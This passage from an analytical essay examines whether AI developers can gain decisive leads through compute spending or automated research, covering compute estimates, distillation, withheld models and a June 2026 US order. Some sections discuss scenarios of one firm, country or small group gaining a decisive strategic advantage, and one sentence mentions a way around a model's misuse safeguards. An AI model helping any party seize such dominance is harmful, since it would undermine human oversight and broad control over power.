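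The other three big spenders belong to larger companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising and has reportedly agreed to rent about $47 billion worth of computing capacity over several years. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. It is hard to tell how much Google's or Meta's models earn by themselves, but both companies could fund their models from advertising for years even if the models earned very little.

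### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of the five developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. The last column gives each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
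| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The worldwide total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and assumes that new chips take three months to install. If they take six months, only about 12 million chips were operating, and every share is a third higher.

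The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts of power, and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives nearly the same number of chips. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a leaked memo in which OpenAI guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That guess seems high because Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, though Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses.

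No developer had close to ten times the compute of any other, and the gap between the leaders has probably narrowed since. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026.

### From compute to months

If a developer has R times as much compute as a rival with equally good software, the rival has to make its software R times as efficient to match it in effective compute. If software efficiency doubles every D months, this takes

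D × log₂ R months.

RAND used a doubling time of six months for software progress. At that rate, ten times the compute, which is 3.32 doublings, is worth about 20 months of software progress (6 × 3.32). If software improves twice as fast, it is worth about 10 months. Chan and colleagues' more recent figure of 4.5 months gives about 15. Estimates for frontier-scale training range widely, from a 2.5-fold improvement a year, which would make ten times the compute worth about 30 months, to a tenfold improvement, which would make it worth 12.

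The table applies the formula to the compute estimates for the end of 2025.

| Compute advantage | Software doubles every 6 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (OpenAI over Google DeepMind) | 0.8 months | 0.6 months | 0.4 months |
| 1.5 times (OpenAI over Anthropic) | 3.3 months | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
| 2.8 times (OpenAI over SpaceXAI) | 9 months | 7 months | 4.5 months |
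| 10 times | 20 months | 15 months | 10 months |

By this measure, money had bought OpenAI a lead of weeks over Google and a few months over Anthropic. Even those leads are uncertain. If Google DeepMind's compute was at the top of its range and OpenAI's was at the bottom, DeepMind had twice as much and was 4.6 months ahead.

The formula leaves out growth in the rival's compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. If a rival's compute grows that fast too, and its software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, its effective compute doubles every 2.6 months. The rival then needs about 8.5 months, not 15, to reach the effective compute that a developer with ten times its compute has today. The leader's effective compute also grows during that time, so the rival stays 8.5 months behind.

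The formula also assumes that the effects of compute and software multiply, so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. If an algorithm helps more in large training runs, as the transformer does, a developer with more compute gains more from the same discovery, and its extra compute gives it a larger advantage than the table shows.

But a developer has to use part of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between customers and research in 2025, while Anthropic used most of its compute for research. If Anthropic's share was 60%, OpenAI had only about 1.2 times as much research compute as Anthropic, which would give it a lead of 1.3 months. Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind may have had more research compute than OpenAI.

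Large leads are expensive because each additional step costs twice as much as the last. Suppose a rival spends $50 billion a year on compute, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026. At a software doubling time of 4.5 months, a developer can buy its first 4.5 months of lead by spending $50 billion a year more than the rival. The next 4.5 months cost another $100 billion a year, and the next another $200 billion. A tenfold spending advantage would cost $500 billion a year in total, roughly half of annual worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers, which was approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

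A dollar also buys more compute for some developers than for others. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays less than half as much for its own chips as OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's, because Google designs its chips and does not pay a cloud company's profit margin. If so, Google gets one doubling of compute, or 4.5 months, for the same spending as OpenAI.

AI revenue can differ by a factor of nearly ten between countries. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If compute differed by the same ratio, the American companies' advantage would put them ahead by 15 months of software progress.

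### What a tenfold larger training run returns

A developer with more compute can also spend it on a single, larger training run. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past runs, that predict how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A common one has the form

error = E + k × C^(−a),

where C is training compute, k is a constant, and E is the part of the error that no amount of compute can remove. Fogelson and colleagues' figure, that halving the error takes 90 times as much compute, implies that a is about 0.15. A tenfold larger run then removes about 30% of the avoidable error, a hundredfold larger run removes 51%, and a thousandfold larger run removes 65%. Each tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the last and removes less error.

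A smaller error can still mean a much more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each doubling of compute adds as much, ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from spring 2026. A tenfold compute advantage would cover about half the gap between those two models, or nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

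Mythos may be an example of spending that let a developer progress sooner. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company appeared to make about six months' progress in two months with Mythos. The model also cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Todd thinks the most likely explanations for the jump are chance, including Anthropic catching up after lagging, and an unusually large increase in training compute. A developer cannot repeat such an increase every two months, so it would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster.

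Developers also have some choice over how large their final training runs are. In 2024 OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for these runs. It could have made them ten times as large without buying more chips, but only by giving up nearly all its other experiments. A developer that is behind in total compute can therefore match a leader's largest model for a while, but it will find fewer improvements for its next one.

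### Fixed and growing advantages

A developer that always has twice its rival's compute stays the equivalent of one software doubling ahead, or about 4.5 months at today's pace. If the spending ratio stays constant, this lead doesn't grow, even if both companies grow enormously. If automated research made software improve ten times as fast, the same advantage would give a lead of about two weeks, though those two weeks would contain about as much progress as 4.5 months do today.

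For the lead to keep growing, the leader's compute has to grow faster than its rival's. Suppose one developer's compute grows fourfold a year and the other's threefold. The ratio between them rises by a third each year, which adds 1.9 months of software progress to the lead. Although the ratio compounds, the lead grows linearly, by about nine months over five years.

Epoch AI applies the same growth rates to OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from 20% of the world's compute. Their combined share would double in about 2.5 years and reach about 80% within five. They would go from a quarter as much compute as everyone else combined to four times as much, a 16-fold change equivalent to 18 months of software progress. If the two grew equally fast, though, neither would gain on the other.

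Whether a lead in compute compounds depends on how much extra revenue extra compute brings in. Suppose two developers spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute, and the leader starts with 1.5 times as much compute. If R times the compute brings in R^1.2 times the revenue, the ratio grows to 2.7 after five rounds of reinvestment. If it brings in only R^0.8 times the revenue, the ratio shrinks to 1.14, and with an exponent of 1 it stays at 1.5.

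The evidence so far does not suggest an exponent above 1. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had about 2.5 times Anthropic's revenue, and at the end of that year it still had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. But by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue, largely because businesses preferred its coding tools.

### The case for compounding

The argument for compounding starts with how quickly revenue can grow once a product succeeds. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay on the state of the industry, argues that success draws investment, customers and talented staff, which lead to further success. It points out that OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead of most competitors before AI tools were good enough to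 speed up research much, so automated research cannot explain their lead.

When chips are scarce, they go to the highest bidder. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, after years of falling about 30% a year. Suppose a leader's model earns $6 for each hour it runs on a chip and a rival's earns $3. Both can make money if a chip rents for $2 an hour, but at $4 only the leader can, and it can then rent the chips the rival gives up.

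Prices could rise much further. Todd estimates that an H100 chip, which rents for around $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. If AI could fully replace a remote worker, the chip's rental price could approach a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Developers whose models could not do that work would find that price very hard to pay.

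Something like this has already happened to SpaceXAI. It built two giant data centers in record time but attracted too few customers to use them fully. It rented the first, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which therefore didn't have to wait for new construction. Based on end-of-2025 figures, this transfer would raise Anthropic's compute advantage over SpaceXAI from 1.9 times to 4.7 times, equivalent to nearly six months of software progress.

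Large, successful companies can also get better terms. Anthropic is replacing its expensive short-term compute with long-term capacity, which requires suppliers and lenders to believe that it will still be paying years from now. Some suppliers have also invested in Anthropic. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors in its May 2026 funding round. Memory is in short supply, and Anthropic expects its relationships with these chip makers to help it expand. A smaller developer would have less to offer them.

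### Rich rivals and interested suppliers

The same essay has some of the best evidence against compounding. Only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a frontier model, and according to the essay, three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) had achieved little success with that spending by spring 2026. If compute reliably brought in customers, Google would have been well ahead.

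But rivals that waste money can keep trying. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and DeepMind was using a little under half of Google's working chips. If Google gave DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have about twice as much compute as OpenAI had at the time. Google is unlikely to go that far, because it would have to stop renting chips to cloud customers and running AI for its advertising business. But by moving some of them, it could respond to a threatening leader faster than anyone could build new data centers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Google's newest model is already taking market share.

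OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on companies that do not want either of them to dominate. The five largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. Amazon and Google each supply both Anthropic and OpenAI, and also develop their own models. A cloud company can charge more when several customers compete for its chips than when one customer dominates, so it has good reason to keep supplying the weaker customers.

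A developer can also lose compute it rents. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, notes that Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month and runs until May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. The six-month gain calculated above could therefore disappear within three months.

Higher chip prices push out weak rivals, but they also reduce how much compute the leader can buy with its income. If prices rise by 30% over a year instead of falling by 30%, the same budget buys 46% less compute. Higher prices hurt a company that rents chips more than one that already owns them, so a shortage that helps Anthropic against SpaceXAI may hurt it against Google.

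Price competition leaves developers less to reinvest. Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to price cuts on new models and contract discounts, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) partly credits OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to aggressive price cuts. When several developers sell similar models, much of the benefit of cheaper and better AI goes to their customers. Anthropic already spends nearly everything it takes in, so it can raise its spending quickly only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors pay the difference.

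### Financing in late 2026

Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Over a year, the slower rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7, compared with about 35 at the faster rate. Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. Sales stalled partly because its newest model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received, even though OpenAI had roughly tripled its compute budget that year.

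Investors have also become more cautious. Forlini links a fall in AI-related shares on December 4 to the news about OpenAI's revenue and to a Senate hearing on Nvidia the day before. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%.

Some of the money is borrowed, in ways that can spread one company's financial trouble to another. For example, a separate company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic stopped making its lease payments, Broadcom could face a large bill for chips it neither owns nor uses.

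Tighter financing affects some developers more than others, which could widen the gap between them. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November from its share sale and a private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). By early December, its shares were trading 45% above the offering price. Meanwhile, OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion, even after lowering its target and valuation.

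OpenAI, however, expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, so its $130 billion would last almost three years at that rate. Anthropic has about $266 billion, about twice OpenAI's total, counting an unused credit line and ignoring what it has spent since September. Even if this bought Anthropic twice as much compute as OpenAI, the advantage would equal one software doubling, or about 4.5 months.

### The supply of chips

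A leader that could raise unlimited money would still be limited by the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the industry because others held most of the world's AI compute. Once they hold most of it themselves, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require worldwide investment in AI hardware to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

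Shortages may come sooner in particular components. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. Manufacturers are running out of phone and laptop capacity to switch to AI, so further growth depends on new factories.

In a chip shortage, the leader could not easily widen its advantage by ordering more chips, and a rival with plenty of money could not easily catch up. The leader could still gain by renting or buying chips from competitors, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, but only while some competitors were willing to give theirs up.

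## Whether rivals can catch up

Automated research and heavy spending can each put a developer in front, but a lead is decisive only if rivals fail to close it. How quickly they close it depends partly on how one measures the distance. A lead in calendar time is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. A lead in capability is the amount of progress that separates them today. For short leads,

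capability lead = calendar lead × pace of progress

If AI progress became ten times faster, a developer's six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead in time and the lead in capability can't both stay the same. Which one changes depends on where the lead came from. A follower that repeats each of the leader's steps six months later stays six months behind, so the capability lead grows tenfold. But if the lead consists of a fixed stock of secret methods that a rival would now need six months to rediscover, a rival working ten times as fast would need only 18 days.

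### Kokotajlo's argument

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could come to dominate even without a sudden explosion. Kokotajlo granted Paul Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects making steady progress. The argument has three steps:

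1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and an AI project could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

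Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

A common objection is that the project would have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets then has the most to work with, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and rely on funding from investors or governments. Leaks and spying depend on people, so they would not speed up tenfold. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

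Kokotajlo's essay overstates the size of the lead. In its main scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which the essay equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and it meets the 30-year standard for a decisive lead only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. That standard is also doubtful. One reader pointed out that the United States had a weapons lead of roughly that size over its opponents in Afghanistan, and the invasion still ended in political defeat.

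Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) explains that the original argument had confused the two kinds of lead. If two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If a strong wind, which represents public research, provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in time shrinks dramatically.

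The size of the effect follows from Kokotajlo's assumption that a project progresses in proportion to its knowledge. If a share s of the leader's progress comes from its own secret research, the capability lead has grown by a factor of 10^s by the time everyone is progressing ten times as fast. The table applies this to a lead that starts at 12 months.

| Share of progress from secret research | Calendar lead at ten times the pace | Capability lead, in years of progress at the original pace |
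|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 months | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.8 months | 3.2 |
| 100% | 12 months | 10 |

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. In the table, a 30% share leaves the company two years of ordinary progress ahead, far short of the 30 years in the original argument, so its share would have to rise during the takeoff. A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the capability lead alone, and Kokotajlo thought it might. That would make the correction less important, since the capability lead grows in every row of the table. But a leader also needs time to turn better technology into factories or weapons, and six weeks is a short time to do that.

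Christiano objected that a project that keeps its technology secret and refuses to sell it earns less than rivals that sell theirs, and so falls behind in compute. He found it plausible that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying.

Followers could also pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo doubted they would manage it, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also thought a coalition that succeeded would be another project with a decisive advantage. If research depends more on compute than on talented people, though, pooling becomes easier, since several companies can rent chips to a joint project.

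### How discoveries spread

Epoch AI has examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Many Chinese developers are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Just knowing that something is possible can sometimes help rivals catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

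Followers also learn from published papers and from researchers who change jobs, but so do leaders. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, so the leaders may well gain more talent than they lose. A follower that learns of a method still has to get it working and then train a model with it, which can take another three months. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying ideas makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

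Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, favors followers more clearly because only they have a stronger model to learn from. It doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But the model being trained can't be too small. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and answers 71.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters gets 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion gets 33.8%.

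Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. At a software doubling time of 4.5 months, a tenfold gap in compute is equivalent to 15 months of software progress. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of four, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold, or 6 months. If it does so by a factor of six, which Epoch AI treats as an upper bound in one case, about 3 months remain. However, distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, and good reasoning also seems to require large-scale training by trial and error.

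Theft could close a gap faster than any of these. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the leader's model at once without repeating the research. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only a tenth as many copies, so stolen weights help a follower less if the leader's advantage comes from the size of its automated workforce.

### The lag in late 2026

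Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the models. These open-weight models make it possible to measure how far behind followers are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the day each model's weights came out and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on a common index.

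| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. A Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry finds a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

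These lags show no clear trend since 2024. If progress has sped up in that time, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability. The comparison covers only public models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different periods.

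Even so, rivals only a few months behind are copying much faster than RAND's simulations allow for. This also matters commercially, because according to Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that pushed Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion.

### Building on the leader's model

Automated research might make catching up even easier. Parker Whitfill, who worked on several of the estimates of research returns described earlier, points out that a leader's models can also do research for its rivals. Suppose a developer uses Model 1 to build Model 2 and Model 2 to build Model 3, then sells access to Model 3. A fast follower can use Model 3 to build Model 4 and take the lead without having paid to develop Models 2 and 3. Whitfill doubts that the leader could easily prevent this by legal or technical means.

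The follower would still be at a disadvantage, because access to Model 3 provides skilled research labor but not the weights or the training methods. The follower has to rediscover those methods before it can build anything better. It also needs compute for experiments and training, and it has to pay the leader for Model 3's work. Meanwhile, the leader has been using Model 3 since before its release. If the leader tests a model for two months before selling it, it has a better model for its own research than the follower does during that time. At ten times today's pace, those two months would produce about as much progress as 20 months do now.

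A leader worried about this could keep Model 3 to itself and sell something weaker or narrower. It could also limit how much work any customer can buy, or hide the model's reasoning so that rivals learn less from its outputs, as OpenAI already does.

### Withheld models and lost revenue

Companies held back models in 2026, though they gave safety as the reason. From April, Anthropic offered its model Mythos only to selected companies and agencies, so they could fix security flaws before attackers found them. In June, OpenAI at first restricted its GPT-5.6 models to "a small group of trusted partners", reportedly because the US government asked it to, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

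The gap between internal and public models may have widened since. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...*, they described internal systems far more capable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had released. Employees were debating whether to keep future models internal, sell narrower products or stop training stronger models, but neither company had announced a plan. Rivals can't distill a model that is kept internal, whatever the reason for withholding it. These accounts come from unnamed people and don't measure the gap in months.

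Holding back a model costs revenue because the models on sale soon face competition. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.1 internal for those 64 days, the model would have launched alongside a free model of equal quality, unless Moonshot needed Fable's outputs to reach that level. The other proprietary developers would also have had more time to win Anthropic's customers.

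A developer could instead stop selling altogether. When Kokotajlo wrote, DeepMind was losing something like $1 billion a year, which its parent company could easily afford. If OpenAI gave up its revenue, about $40 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, and kept spending as much as before, its money would last about 18 months instead of almost three years. It could then use for research the roughly half of its compute that serves customers. Chan and colleagues estimate that fully automated research would take 17 months to reach ten times today's pace, slightly less time than the money would last. A developer that had already automated its research might therefore be able to afford total secrecy, but one that expected to need several more years probably could not.

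### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could keep more of its technology at home than a company that depends on customers, and it starts with far more resources. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone.

Under ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can use its output to make more labor, which makes more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with

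Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is output, Y₀ is its starting value and k is a constant. The growth rate at any time is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows a leader that starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else together starts at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
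| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rest of the world stays 8.3 years behind, but the leader's share rises because, as growth speeds up, more growth happens in 8.3 years. By year 16.5 the leader is growing 600% a year, so the argument depends on growth becoming extremely fast. Davidson thinks labor and infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

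The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries can trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. That figure is right if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

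No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a case where it reduces every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's output, and it would be growing so fast that it might recover within weeks or months. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

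Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computation, made such models easier to reproduce. Foreign buyers can take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works. American AI companies would also compete to sell their systems to foreign factories. An AI might teach German workers to build better robots in existing German plants, leaving the new robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block such transfers. Such an effort might come from an American-led bloc acting against authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power.

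A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong thinks that secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems do all the research, because no human will know anything worth leaking and human spies will have nowhere to work. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. Automating research might protect training methods, but products sold abroad would still reveal a good deal.

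The leader could also claim resources in space that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, its lead could become permanent instead of fading once everyone reached the limits of technology.

### What one firm would need

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could do the same. It would have to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before another company caught up.

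The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, far too much for the company to buy. If the company acquires $1 trillion and uses it to build more, it would pass the rest of the world after nine doublings, with $512 trillion. This would take nine months if its capital doubled every month. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AI matched human abilities, and at that rate the company would need nine years. Davidson later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company would be using the much better AI available after a software explosion.

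The monopoly has to last through all nine doublings. If rivals were three months behind, as the best open-weight developers are now, capital would have to double every ten days. Withholding models could extend the monopoly, and a company is better placed than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals. But a company could not build factories on this scale in secret, and its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

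### The June 2026 order

The US government has already shown that it can take a leading model off the market in a day. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

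The dispute concerned a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thinks the government most likely relied on export control law, which it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model.

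On June 26 the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, Tech Policy Press reports in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

Fable was off the market for 19 days, about a fifth of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model in December. At ten times today's pace, 19 days would bring about as much progress as six months does now. But the order mainly stopped sales, and Chatham House points out that restricting models just before release does not slow development. A company that used its best model only internally would have fewer sales for a government to stop, and the government might know less about the model. Still, an order that covers foreign employees can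 disrupt research. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and in the long run make it hard for American developers to hire foreign talent.

Government action can also shift a lead from one company to another. Anthropic's models were unavailable while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic considered just as capable of finding the same flaws, stayed on sale. Such action can also push customers toward foreign suppliers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the order as a signal to foreign buyers not to build their future on American AI. Open-weight models are an obvious alternative because nobody can switch them off remotely.

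The government may want the lead for itself. Chatham House reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the company was fighting the Defense Department in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". Such a company can still need its government's permission to sell its models, even if it is far ahead of its competitors.

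## What each route predicts for investment, compute and capability data

How rivals should respond to a leader depends on where the lead came from. In RAND's tests, measures such as cutting off hardware often stopped a leader growing through investment, but rarely stopped one whose AI was improving itself. The two kinds of lead can look alike from outside, so it makes sense to decide what would count as evidence of each before looking at the results.

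A large capability gap alone is not evidence for either route. Accelerating improvement in the leader's software would support the research route if each speed-up followed the leader's use of better models in research and was larger than extra chips could explain. The spending route would gain support if the leader's income and compute kept growing faster than its rivals' while its software was only about as good as theirs.

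### Splitting a gap into compute and software

Effective compute is compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the logarithm of a gap between two developers is a sum:

log₂(effective compute ratio) = log₂(compute ratio) + log₂(software efficiency ratio)

Suppose the leader has four times the follower's compute and eight times its effective compute. The leader's software must then be twice as efficient. Its lead is three doublings of effective compute, two from buying more compute and one from better software. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the lead is equivalent to 13.5 months of software progress, and the extra compute accounts for 9 of those months.

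Which part is growing matters more. Suppose that a year later the gap is 32-fold, or five doublings. If the leader still has four times the compute, its software advantage has grown from one doubling to three. If it now has 16 times the compute, its software advantage is still one doubling, and the whole increase came from buying more compute. A growing software advantage is consistent with self-improvement but doesn't prove it, because the leader may have hired better researchers or run more experiments.

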